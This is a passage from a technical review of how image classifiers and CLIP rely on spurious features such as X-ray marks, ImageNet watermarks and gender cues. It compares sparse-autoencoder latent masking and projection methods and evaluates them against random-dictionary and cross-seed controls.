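The test set contained 25 negative pictures from GitHub and 45 from the NIH, so the false positive rates correspond to 10 errors, all on GitHub pictures. Heatmaps of the classifier's decisions highlighted the letters and marks that hospitals print on X-rays, and in the NIH pictures these were often in the upper right corner.

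The errors are consistent with the classifier having learned to recognise NIH pictures, but they don't prove that the printed marks were the cause. X-rays from different hospitals also differ in contrast, resolution and patients, and Kauffmann and colleagues didn't erase the marks and classify the pictures again. The 40% rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 25 negative pictures from GitHub.

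*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) added watermarks to chest X-rays to match each diagnosis, then fine-tuned two sets of networks of the same design, one of which had been pretrained in the CLIP style. When the watermarks in the test images pointed to the wrong diagnosis, the AUC of the ordinary networks fell to 0.012, meaning they ranked almost every pair of patients the wrong way round. The CLIP-style networks also learned the shortcut but relied on it less. Training on captions therefore seems to protect a classifier somewhat against marks that correlate with the labels, even though CLIP itself is sensitive to text.

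### Watermarks and the "carton" class

The best-known watermark shortcut comes from ImageNet, where many training pictures for the class "carton" (a cardboard box) have Chinese characters across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton pictures in the validation set have them. A standard ResNet-50 scored 48% on validation cartons and 76% across all classes.

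To test the dependence, Li and colleagues added a transparent watermark to every validation picture. The watermark repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut", which has nothing to do with cartons. The table shows changes in percentage points, and its last column gives the change in the probability of "carton", averaged over the pictures of all 1,000 classes.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on cartons | Mean probability of "carton" |
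|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet | −8.7 | +34 | +1.20 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP data, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | −6.5 to −7.9 | +16 to +24 | +0.32 to +0.35 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M, zero-shot | −4.9 | +12 | +0.03 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B, zero-shot | −3.6 | +16 | +0.03 |

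The carton results fit both parts of the argument about probes and prompts. Zero-shot CLIP already associates watermarks with "carton", and it could have learned this from web data, since Li and colleagues found watermarked carton pictures in LAION, a public collection of web images and captions used to train CLIP models. Training on ImageNet's labels seems to strengthen the association, since the probability of "carton" rose at least ten times as much in the fine-tuned models as in zero-shot CLIP. The comparison isn't clean, because the fine-tuned models are smaller and fine-tuning changes the whole encoder, whereas a probe leaves it frozen.

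The carton gains for zero-shot CLIP are also small in absolute terms. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so gains of 12 and 16 points are net gains of 6 and 8 pictures. Since the average probability of "carton" hardly changed, most of the loss in overall accuracy probably comes from the watermark hiding part of the object or pushing the picture towards classes other than carton.

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet with 998 pictures, with and without a watermark of seven random characters, and measured how well each class score separated the two versions. Up to 285 of the 1,000 class scores in a single network were sensitive to Chinese watermarks, including those for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". The classes most sensitive to Latin letters were ones where text belongs, such as "web site" and "book jacket".

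They also tested a way to make probes less sensitive to watermarks. They froze a DenseNet-161 network, ranked its last-layer neurons by their sensitivity to Chinese watermarks, and trained a new linear classifier without the most sensitive neurons, on a different dataset with 256 classes. Leaving out 0.5% of the neurons was enough to make the new class scores much less sensitive to the watermarks, and leaving out up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. The network isn't CLIP, and the classifier was trained without those neurons from the start. The experiment therefore doesn't show how an existing classifier would respond to losing them.

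*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) reports the carton shortcut in another ImageNet network, VGG16. Its method finds the directions in a layer that contribute most to a prediction, whereas an SAE finds those that best reconstruct the activation. The method is therefore less likely than an SAE to return directions that the classifier ignores.

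Li and colleagues showed that a watermark in an image changes CLIP's zero-shot predictions. Dreyer and colleagues found a watermark latent in CLIP ViT-L/14 but didn't ablate it, so their work doesn't show whether watermarks change predictions through that latent.

### Editing latents under a trained head

The missing experiment would edit a latent and leave the classifier fixed. Stevens and co-authors (2025) used a design of this kind: they edited SAE latents and read the result with a trained head, which is a small classifier on top of a frozen encoder. If the head is linear and reads the same activation that the SAE reconstructs, the effect of an edit is simple to calculate. Setting latent j to a value s and keeping the reconstruction error changes the score by exactly

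(s − aⱼ)(w · vⱼ)

No normalisation or later layer alters the effect, so the score changes by the same amount whatever else is in the picture. If the head receives the reconstruction instead, the score also loses w · ε(x), which may be large because a trained head's weights can lie partly along directions that the dictionary doesn't capture.

The same arithmetic would connect the melanoma latents to the recolouring test. Write Δ for the change that recolouring causes in a quantity. The change in the probe's score is then

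w · Δx = Σⱼ Δaⱼ(w · vⱼ) + w · Δε

An experimenter could measure how much of the shift towards "non-melanoma" goes through the two tint latents, how much goes through other latents, and how much the dictionary fails to capture. If the two latents accounted for only a tenth of the shift, the recolouring would still show that the probe depends on red, but the latents would explain little of how.

Measuring the same edit with both the linear probe and the text prompts would also test the claim about training directly. If ablating a tint latent changed the probe's score but not the zero-shot margin, the probe's dependence on tint would have come from the labelled data. For watermarks, the experimenter would add the characters to the carton pictures, ablate the watermark latents while keeping the dictionary's reconstruction error, and check whether the extra correct answers disappear for both the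 probe and the prompts. Dreyer and colleagues' ViT-L/14 was trained on different data from the models that Li and colleagues tested, so the experimenter would first have to confirm that it has the carton shortcut.

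## Removing gender information by masking latents or by projection

Dreyer and colleagues made their melanoma probe less sensitive to red by retraining it, which left CLIP's image vectors unchanged. Researchers who want to remove gender often edit the vectors instead, so that the change affects every search and classifier that uses them. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this on the final image vectors of CLIP ViT-B/16, using an SAE with 16,384 latents. Masking subtracts chosen latents, while projection removes everything along chosen directions. The paper reports that projection improved a measure of gender balance 3.2-fold over the usual SAE method, but most of that gain comes from choosing different latents.

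### Searches for hair colour and for burglars

Bărbălau and colleagues used two datasets. On CelebA, the task concerns hair colour, and gender is the spurious feature. On FairFace, which has over 100,000 photographs of faces, the queries are stereotypes such as "burglar" or "violent person". A face doesn't show whether someone is a burglar, so these searches have no correct answer. If the results contain a larger share of men than the dataset does, CLIP probably associates the query with men.

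They took the 500 pictures that best matched each query and compared the share of each gender among them, q, with its share in the dataset, p. The KL divergence is the sum of q ln(q/p) over the genders, and MaxSkew is the largest value of ln(q/p). Both are zero when the shares match. If half the dataset is men and 350 of the 500 results are men, MaxSkew is 0.34 and the KL divergence is about 0.08.

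A low score can also mean that the edit has ruined the vectors. If the vectors carried no information, the search would return 500 random pictures and the KL divergence would average about 0.001. A second measure is therefore needed to check that the vectors are still useful. For CelebA, Bărbălau and colleagues report the AUC for hair colour in the worst group, where 0.5 is chance, but neither average accuracy nor worst-group accuracy. FairFace has labels only for gender, race and age, so they had no comparable task there.

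### What each method takes out

Masking is an error-preserving ablation of the chosen latents, S. It passes on

x − Σ aⱼvⱼ over S

Bărbălau and colleagues call this "masked reconstruction", but according to their appendix, they subtracted the latents from the original vector instead of decoding the remaining latents.

Projection uses the SAE's encoder instead of its decoder. The encoder first computes a pre-activation for each latent,

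zⱼ = eⱼ · (x − b) + cⱼ

where eⱼ is the latent's encoder direction and cⱼ is a constant. The latent's activation is zⱼ if this exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. The encoder direction can differ from the decoder direction vⱼ, and Bărbălau and colleagues argue that eⱼ is the better guide to where gender lies in the vector.

The simpler version of the method seems to project out all the chosen encoder directions at once. This makes every eⱼ · x zero, so each chosen pre-activation zⱼ is the same for all pictures. Masking doesn't guarantee this, because it changes nothing on a picture where the latent is below its threshold, even though zⱼ may still differ between men and women there.

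The second version removes only one direction. It fits a logistic regression that predicts gender from the chosen pre-activations, uses the regression's weights wⱼ to combine the encoder directions into g = Σ wⱼeⱼ, and passes on

x − ((x · g) / (g · g)) g

That regression now gives every picture the same score. Another classifier might still predict gender, since gender can also affect parts of the vector orthogonal to g.

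A made-up example shows the differences. Three numbers represent each picture. The first is for gender (positive for men), the second for general features of a person such as hair and eyes, and the third for everything else. In both the encoder and the decoder, the latent for men has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the latent for women has (−0.6, 0.8, 0). The constants are zero and the threshold is 1.5, so only the latent for the person's gender is active, with a value of 2.2.

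| Edit | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2, 3) | (−1, 2, 3) |
| Masking | (−0.32, 0.24, 3) | (0.32, 0.24, 3) |
| Projecting out both directions | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Projecting out their difference | (0, 2, 3) | (0, 2, 3) |

Masking the latents subtracts too much gender, so the man and the woman swap sides and a classifier could still separate them. It also removes most of the general features. Projecting out both latents' directions removes all the gender information and all the general features. Projecting out the difference between the two directions removes only gender, because the part the latents share cancels.

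Bărbălau and colleagues give this as the reason for the second version, and say that real latents represent mixtures such as "human + male" and "human + female". The cancellation will be less exact in a trained dictionary than in the example.

### Three ways to choose the latents

In every experiment, Bărbălau and colleagues chose 16 latents with the help of reference pictures labelled for gender. They compared three rules:

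- The CLIP score rule ranks latents by how closely their pre-activations follow the similarity between each picture and texts such as "a photo of a male".
- The linear probe rule trains a classifier to predict gender from all the pre-activations and ranks latents by the size of their weights.
- Stylist, an earlier method for detecting novelty, ranks latents by how far apart the distributions of their pre-activations are for men and for women.

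The table gives the CelebA results.

| Latents chosen by | Removal | KL divergence | MaxSkew | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 0.114 | 0.294 | 0.755 |
| CLIP score | Masking | 0.101 | 0.237 | 0.748 |
| CLIP score | Projection, 16 directions | 0.165 | 0.309 | 0.744 |
| CLIP score | Projection, one direction | 0.123 | 0.317 | 0.753 |
| Linear probe | Masking | 0.260 | 0.574 | 0.521 |
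| Linear probe | Projection, 16 directions | 0.056 | 0.250 | 0.632 |
| Linear probe | Projection, one direction | 0.104 | 0.288 | 0.751 |
| Stylist | Masking | 0.061 | 0.263 | 0.528 |
| Stylist | Projection, 16 directions | 0.035 | 0.235 | 0.629 |
| Stylist | Projection, one direction | 0.079 | 0.261 | 0.752 |

The latents chosen by the CLIP score rule mostly made little difference. On FairFace they did harm, since projecting out the 16 directions it chose raised the KL divergence from 0.130 to 0.346. Projecting out 16 directions lowered it to 0.042 when the linear probe chose them and to 0.048 when Stylist did. Stylist was better on CelebA and the linear probe slightly better on FairFace, so neither of these two rules is clearly better.

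Using decoder directions instead of encoder directions left more gender information in the vectors. With Stylist's latents and 16 directions, the KL divergence on CelebA was 0.067 with decoder directions and 0.035 with encoder directions. The AUC was slightly higher with decoder directions (0.652 against 0.629), so the encoder directions also removed slightly more information about hair.

### Where the 3.2-fold gain comes from

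The 3.2-fold improvement is from masking the linear probe's latents (KL divergence 0.260) to projection with Stylist's latents (0.079), so both the latents and the removal method change. With masking, switching from the linear probe's latents to Stylist's lowers the divergence from 0.260 to 0.061, a 4.2-fold improvement. With Stylist's latents, switching from masking to projecting out one direction raises it from 0.061 to 0.079. Projection reduces the divergence 2.5-fold with the linear probe's latents, but that is because masking those latents does so badly. Masking them makes the search more than twice as unbalanced as leaving the vectors alone, and the result varies widely between data splits (0.260 ± 0.154).

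Both methods start from the original vector, so none of the gap comes from discarding the reconstruction error. But projection also removes some gender information that masking leaves in the error and in the unselected latents, and the results don't show how much was in each. An experimenter could find out by splitting x · g into the contributions of the chosen latents, the other latents and the error, and comparing each between men and women.

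The stronger argument for projection is that it preserved more information about hair colour. Masking 16 latents with either of the two better rules lowered the AUC almost to chance, while removing one direction left it at 0.75. But projecting out 16 directions lowered it to 0.63, so the benefit comes largely from removing only a single contrast between men and women. The lowest KL divergences on CelebA all came with a large loss of information about hair, and some of the apparent fairness may just come from damaging the representation. Bărbălau and colleagues don't report a control with random latents or random directions, which would show how much.

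On FairFace the gain over masking was only 1.2-fold. The FairFace figures for their method match the version with 16 directions, whereas the headline CelebA result uses the version with one. The 16 directions did damage on CelebA, and the FairFace test could not show whether they did the same there.

Another comparison gives better evidence that the dictionary helps. Bărbălau and colleagues trained a gender classifier directly on the image vectors, without an SAE, and projected out its direction. On CelebA this gave a KL divergence of 0.146, which is worse than for the unedited vectors. When they built the direction from 16 encoder directions instead, the KL divergence was 0.079. The AUC was 0.75 in both cases. They suggest that using only a few latents stops the gender classifier from relying on spurious correlations in the reference pictures.

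### Race and age

Bărbălau and colleagues acknowledge that combining latents into one direction works only for an attribute with two values, and they tested only gender. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested gender, race and age, also on CLIP ViT-B/16 and FairFace. They trained an SAE on faces without using the labels. For each group, they then found the latents that were active on at least 90% of that group's pictures but on less than 90% of each other group's, and chose the one with the highest average activation.

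They set these latents to zero, decoded the rest and mixed the result with the original vector in the proportion α. The outcome is

x − α(Σ aⱼvⱼ + ε)

so the edit discards a share α of the reconstruction error along with the latents. The main experiments used α = 0.6. The next table shows MaxSkew, multiplied by 100, for α = 1, where the whole error is lost.

| Imbalance measured | Random latents off | Gender latents off | Age latents off | Race latents off |
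|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.6 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 11.3 |
| Age | 90.1 | 89.9 | 72.7 | 87.8 |
| Race | 57.6 | 56.8 | 63.0 | 43.5 |

Only about 20 latents are active on a picture, so random latents are nearly always off already, and the first column is close to the effect of replacing the vector with its reconstruction. Turning off the gender latents improved the gender balance by only 0.1 more. In a run with almost the same results, the unedited vectors had a gender skew of 18.8, so nearly all of the fall from 18.8 to 10.5 comes from the reconstruction.

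Turning off the age and race latents lowered the matching skew by 17.4 and 14.1 more than turning off random latents. With α = 0.6 the differences were 12.6 and 5.2. This is good evidence that CLIP's searches depend on these latents. But at α = 1, accuracy on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, fell from 99.5% to 59.1%, probably because a dictionary trained on faces reconstructs other pictures badly. At α = 0.6 it was 97.5%.

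The latents were not fully separate either. Turning off the age latents improved the gender balance but made the racial balance worse. An and colleagues found that 10 of the 25 age latents they identified responded mostly to one gender. FairFace has equal numbers of men and women overall but not within each age group.

The edited vectors still represent gender, race and age. A classifier's accuracy fell from 95.9% on the original vectors to 92.7% on the fully reconstructed ones for gender, from 71.0% to 62.6% for race, and from 55.6% to 51.4% for age. A more balanced search therefore doesn't show that the edit removed the attribute.

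### Editing the query instead of the pictures

On 25 stereotype prompts with α = 0.6, An and colleagues lowered the gender skew from 32.5 to 18.3 by editing the image vectors and to 8.1 by editing the vector of the query, using a second SAE trained on captions. Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM*, edited only the queries. Their method replaces each latent's activation a with

Ma + (1 − M)m

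where m is the latent's typical activation on neutral sentences. M is above 1 for latents that are characteristic of the query and below 1 for latents that are characteristic of one gender or race. The decoder then turns the result into a new text vector, without restoring the reconstruction error.

One variant uses no list of genders or races. It takes the median latent activations over ten paraphrases of the query and weakens every latent that isn't typical of them. For this variant, Guimard and colleagues also ran the steps separately, which shows where the improvement comes from. These are the KL divergences for stereotype prompts on FairFace with ViT-B/16:

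| Query vector | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.237 | 0.139 |
| Median vector of the paraphrases, no SAE | 0.143 | 0.131 |
| Median latents of the paraphrases, decoded unchanged | 0.139 | 0.078 |
| Same, with latents weakened before decoding | 0.170 | 0.088 |

For race, averaging over paraphrases produced almost all of the gain without an SAE. For gender, most of the gain came from passing the paraphrases through the SAE without changing any latents. Weakening the latents made both results slightly worse, so this test gives no evidence that those latents caused the imbalance.

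Classification gave a different result. On blond hair in CelebA with the larger ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 78.0% for the original queries, 64.0% when the paraphrases' latents were decoded unchanged, and 74.5% after weakening. Weakening therefore recovered most, but not all, of the accuracy lost in the earlier steps. The variant that uses gender prompts reached 82.4%, which is 4.4 points above the original queries.

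Guimard and colleagues also found that projection destroys content, the opposite of what Bărbălau and colleagues concluded. They edited prompts such as "a photo of a female doctor" for 100 professions and measured the similarity to the unedited "a photo of a doctor". The similarity was 0.415 after an older projection method and 0.878 after theirs. The older method projects out the directions of whole gender prompts, so it probably also removes what those prompts share with every other prompt, like the projection of both directions in the example above. Their method had an advantage, since it used the neutral profession prompt to decide which latents to keep. But the older projection also did badly on FairFace searches, raising the gender KL divergence from 0.139 to 0.335.

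Editing pictures and queries together can work better than editing either alone. When Bărbălau and colleagues combined their projection with BendVLM, which adjusts each query using labelled pictures, the KL divergence on CelebA fell from 0.019 with BendVLM alone to 0.010.

### When the task needs gender

Removing gender completely would help in the hair-colour task of Bărbălau and colleagues, but it would make the CelebA test of Joseph and colleagues impossible, because gender was the target in that test. Whether a latent is spurious therefore depends on the task.

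Projection makes the problem easy to see. After removing g from a picture's vector, its dot product with a text vector t is

x · t − (x · g)(g · t) / (g · g)

Removing g from the text vector instead of the picture gives the same result. So, apart from normalisation, erasing gender from all pictures has the same effect as erasing it from every query, including "a female doctor", where the user has asked for it. SANER, which An and colleagues compare with their method, avoids this by editing queries individually and changing only those that don't mention the attribute.

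Removing gender information can also remove information about features correlated with gender. An and colleagues found that one "female" latent in a dictionary trained on CelebA also responded to hairstyle. In a hair-colour task, turning off such a latent would remove some of the evidence for the correct answer.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, tested how masking SAE latents affects gender classification. They trained one SAE on both the image and text vectors of CLIP ViT-B/32 and sorted its latents by whether pictures or captions activated them more. They then zeroed one kind at a time and classified each picture as male or female by comparing its remaining latents with those of the two labels. The probability of the original label fell from 0.834 to 0.785 when they zeroed the latents that respond mainly to pictures, and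 to 0.815 when they zeroed random ones. The first drop, 4.9 points, is only 3 points larger than the drop from the random control.

Yan and colleagues also report that removing these latents had a larger effect on pictures of women (17.65) than on pictures of men (5.64). Any weighted average of these numbers would be at least 5.64, but the overall loss was 4.9 points, so they are probably on a different scale. The classifier takes the latents directly as input, so the experiment doesn't test CLIP's own zero-shot predictions.

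An experiment on sexual objectification, posted on an online forum, used only 280 photographs, 140 of partly undressed women and 140 of the same women in shirts. It measured how much splicing in the SAE's reconstruction changed the similarity between each photograph and its text. The average change of 0.003 to 0.004 is the effect of the whole SAE, not of any latent for undress. The SAEs were trained on the same 280 photographs, so the result may not hold for others.

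## Checks with random dictionaries and repeated training seeds

Most of the experiments so far use a single trained dictionary, and their results often changed with the latents the researchers selected. If CLIP depends on a feature, the effect of removing it should persist when the dictionary changes. Researchers can check this by comparing the trained SAE with one that has random directions, or by retraining the SAE from different random starting weights (a different seed) and repeating the ablation. None of the CLIP latent ablations described above includes either check, so the available evidence comes from language models, two other image encoders and a toy model.

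### Freezing parts of an SAE at random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3 while holding some of the weights at or near their random starting values. They used three versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay random and everything else trains.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder directions, which determine the inputs that activate each latent, stay random. Only the thresholds and the decoder train.
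- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher.

They compared these versions with fully trained SAEs on four measures, including "causal editing", which uses the RAVEL benchmark. For a statement such as "Paris is in France", the experimenter computes the latents for "Paris" and "Tokyo", then trains a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still treats French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the target attribute and how well it leaves the others unchanged.

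The next table gives the scores for one SAE design with about 160 active latents per token. The random directions were drawn uniformly from all possible directions.

| SAE | Variance explained, Gemma layer 12 | Causal editing, Gemma layer 12 | Causal editing, Gemma layer 19 | Causal editing, Llama layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.720 | 0.512 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.728 | 0.509 | 0.519 |
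| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.641 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Frozen decoder | 43% | 0.562 | 0.492 | 0.486 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how closely the soft-frozen version (0.73) matches the trained one (0.72), and conclude that causal editing can't distinguish learned directions from random ones. The difference is well within the standard deviation between seeds, which is 0.04 to 0.05 at this layer. But two details weaken their conclusion.

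An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it never alters the target attribute and always preserves the others. One frozen dictionary for Llama explained 0% of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same design. At Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, even the trained SAEs were barely better than no edit, so a small gap between trained and frozen SAEs there is weak evidence about random directions. At Gemma's layer 12, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above 0.5, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder 0.06. Fully random decoder directions therefore achieved about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain.

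The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has turned by 37 degrees, so it can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore align a soft-frozen latent with a feature far more closely than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature is very unlikely to have a similarity of 0.8 or more to any latent's starting direction. This rules out close alignment but not partial alignment, which may be enough when the mask can combine many latents.

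The trained SAE scored significantly higher on causal editing than the frozen version in 20 of 30 comparisons, which covered all the models, SAE designs and frozen versions. The frozen versions are therefore a useful control, but they don't show that training an SAE contributes nothing.

### The comparison on CLIP

In an appendix on CLIP ViT-B/32, Korznikov and colleagues compared the SAEs that Joseph and colleagues released for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 with SAEs of the same shape that had random, untrained weights. From each SAE, they chose latents that were active less than 0.1% of the time and looked at ImageNet images that activated them at four different strengths. They didn't measure the effects of causal edits.

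Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings than latents from the random SAEs. Many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference from the random SAEs wasn't always clear. The appendix gives no scores, so it is at most a reason for caution when naming latents from their top images. It gives no evidence about whether ablating trained latents changes CLIP's predictions more than ablating random ones.

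### What a random dictionary could reproduce

A small gap on CLIP would affect some claims more than others. Suppose an experimenter selects latents that are more active on pictures with water, as Joseph and colleagues did, and ablates them while keeping the reconstruction error. Write Δ for the difference between the average over pictures with water and the average over pictures without it. The constant b cancels, so for any dictionary

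Δx = Σⱼ Δaⱼvⱼ + Δε

Ablating a selected set S of latents leaves a difference of Δx − Σ_{j∈S} Δaⱼvⱼ between the two kinds of picture. If the dictionary reconstructs the activations reasonably well, ablating the latents with the largest Δaⱼ can remove much of this difference, even if no single direction vⱼ represents water. A dictionary with frozen random directions could therefore also raise accuracy for waterbirds on land.

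Such a result would still show that CLIP's predictions depend on something that distinguishes the two kinds of picture, but not that training the SAE had isolated a water feature, or that any of the selected latents should be called one. If random dictionaries did nearly as well, that would remove most of the support for claims about particular latents but only slightly weaken the claim that CLIP uses the background.

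The selection step needs the same control. In another test, Korznikov and colleagues chose the latent whose average activation differed most between texts with and without a concept, then measured how well it predicted the concept. At one sparsity level, the frozen decoder and the trained SAE both reached an accuracy of 0.70. They point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance. Finding latents that pass a threshold on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has a background latent.

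The CLIP studies used random controls for other purposes. Joseph and colleagues drew their random latents from the trained dictionary, which tests the selection of latents but not the training of the SAE. Their neuron control uses untrained directions, but far fewer of them. Liu and colleagues came closest when they used random directions to find the heads that read text, but they ablated whole heads rather than latents.

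A frozen-decoder control for Waterbirds would use the same pictures, selection rule and thresholds as the trained SAE. The experimenter should compare both the gain in the worst group and the losses in the other groups, because a random direction overlaps with information about birds as well as backgrounds. If the trained dictionary achieved the same gain with smaller losses, that would be good evidence that training had separated bird information from background information.

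### Directions that training misses

A synthetic experiment in the same paper suggests that trained dictionaries are most likely to miss rare features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

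Real activations don't follow this recipe, and the fourth design's advantage disappeared on Gemma. The result is still relevant to spurious features that are rare in the SAE's training images, such as a particular watermark, because the dictionary can reconstruct most of the activation without giving such a feature its own direction.

### Ablating matched latents from two training runs

Li (2026) tested whether ablating a latent has the same effect when the SAE comes from another seed (*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*). The study used the image encoders DINOv2, which is trained without captions, and SigLIP, which is trained on image-caption pairs as CLIP is, but with a different loss. For each of three set-ups, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in seed, then drew 128 latents at random from each.

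The test has three steps:

1. Subtract one latent's contribution from every token, which keeps the reconstruction error, and run the remaining layers. Call the change in the encoder's output δ.
2. Find the latent's match in the second SAE. The matching pairs each latent of one SAE with exactly one latent of the other, so that the total cosine similarity of the paired decoder directions is as high as possible.
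3. Ablate the match in the same way, with the second SAE computing its own activations, and call the change δ′.

The pair passes if

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

where the sums run over all the test pictures. This allows the two effects to differ by at most half the size of the first. A match that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much just passes.

Each of the 640 sampled latents has a match in four other SAEs, so each set-up has 2,560 pairs.

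| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in each SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average active latents per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Matched pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Pairs that pass, one vector per image | 326 (13%) | 1,094 (43%) | 1,770 (69%) |
| Latents that pass in all four other SAEs | 50 (8%) | 211 (33%) | 368 (58%) |
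| Pairs with a random-decoder SAE that pass | 0 of 3,200 | 0 of 3,200 | 0 of 3,200 |
| Pairs with shuffled matches that pass | 0 of 1,536 | 0 of 1,536 | 0 of 1,536 |

The fifth row is the strictest because it requires the same effect in every SAE. The fourth row uses only the vector a classifier would receive, instead of every token (the class token for DINOv2 and the pooled image vector for SigLIP). This hardly changes the pass rates, so the disagreement isn't confined to patch tokens that a classifier would ignore.

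The limit matters less than the set-up. Raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the pass rate at DINOv2's layer 6 from 12% to only 16%. The counts were also stable, changing by at most 12 pairs on 500 new photographs.

Li developed the test on an earlier set of SAEs for DINOv2's layer 11, which had 6,144 latents and a pass rate of 41%. Halving the number of latents raised the pass rate to 70%. A larger dictionary probably has more ways to divide the same activation among its latents, and each seed leads to a different division.

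### Why similar directions can have different effects

Two latents can have nearly the same decoder direction and still be active in different places. Let aₜ be the first latent's activation on token t and v its direction, with a′ₜ and v′ for the match. The relative difference between their contributions at the edited layer is

Σₜ ‖a′ₜv′ − aₜv‖² / Σₜ aₜ² = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

c is the cosine similarity between the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity between the two lists of activations, and r is the ratio of the lists' norms, √(Σa′ₜ² / Σaₜ²). The formula follows from expanding the square, because both directions have length 1.

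For example, suppose ten patches show water. The first latent has an activation of 1 on all ten, and its match has the same direction but an activation of 1 on only five of them. Then c = 1, while r and ρ are both about 0.71, and the difference is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. This is twice the limit, even though the directions are identical. Ablating the second latent would remove the water feature from only five of the ten patches.

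For given c and ρ, the smallest possible difference is 1 − c²ρ². For it to be 0.25 or less, cρ must be at least 0.87, so if c is 0.96, the activations must have a similarity of at least 0.90. Highly similar directions are therefore necessary but not sufficient. At DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity above 0.7 failed the test.

The same calculation shows that the random-decoder control is easy to beat. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction among 6,144 random ones has a similarity of only about 0.13, so the difference at the edited layer can't fall below about 0.98. Such a pair has almost no chance of passing, whatever its activations. A harder version of the control used a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents, which could in principle produce any direction, and fitted it to the first latent's contribution.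 No random-decoder pair passed this version either.

This is compatible with the results on frozen dictionaries because the two studies tested different things. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether some selection of latents could produce a useful edit, while Li tested whether a second dictionary could reproduce the effect of one particular latent. A random dictionary might do well on the first test and fail the second.

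The weighted sum also tests whether the second trained SAE has merely split a latent into several. If it had, combining those latents should have made many failed pairs pass. But the number of passing pairs rose only from 304 to 345 at DINOv2's layer 6, and from 1,057 to 1,104 for SigLIP.

The difference at the edited layer predicts the result at the output well. A limit of 0.25 on this difference gave the wrong prediction for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each set-up, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based only on the similarity of the encoder and decoder directions. Measuring it is also faster, taking about 0.01 seconds per pair at DINOv2's layer 6, compared with 1.08 seconds for running the later layers. But one pair kept failing on new pictures with a difference of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, so the later layers can enlarge a small difference.

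### What the pass rates imply for CLIP

Li didn't test CLIP, and the closest model Li tested was SigLIP. Li also trained the SAEs on only 4,000 photographs, while Joseph and colleagues trained their CLIP dictionaries on ImageNet. More training data might make the latents more stable, but the CLIP dictionaries are also much wider, with 30,000 to 65,536 latents, which might make them less stable. The pass rates for CLIP could therefore be higher or lower than Li's.

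Li drew latents at random rather than choosing ones that responded to spurious features. Li tried to name them using the object outlines that come with the photographs, but only 3 to 65 of the 640 latents in each set-up had at least half of their activation inside one category of object. The outlined categories do not include backgrounds, colour casts or watermarks. In most of the SAEs, the latents that passed in all other seeds explained more of the activation's variance than random sets of the same size, so prominent latents may be more stable than average. It is unknown whether this includes latents for water or hair colour.

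The pass rule also uses the whole output vector, whereas a zero-shot prediction depends on one direction in it, the difference between two text vectors. Suppose the first ablation changes the output by a vector of length 1, with a component of 0.3 along the direction that separates waterbird from landbird. The effect of a passing match can differ from this by a vector of length 0.5, so its component could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8, and a negative component would push the prediction the other way. Conversely, two latents can fail the test and still have the same effect on the margin, if their effects differ only in directions perpendicular to the difference between the text vectors.

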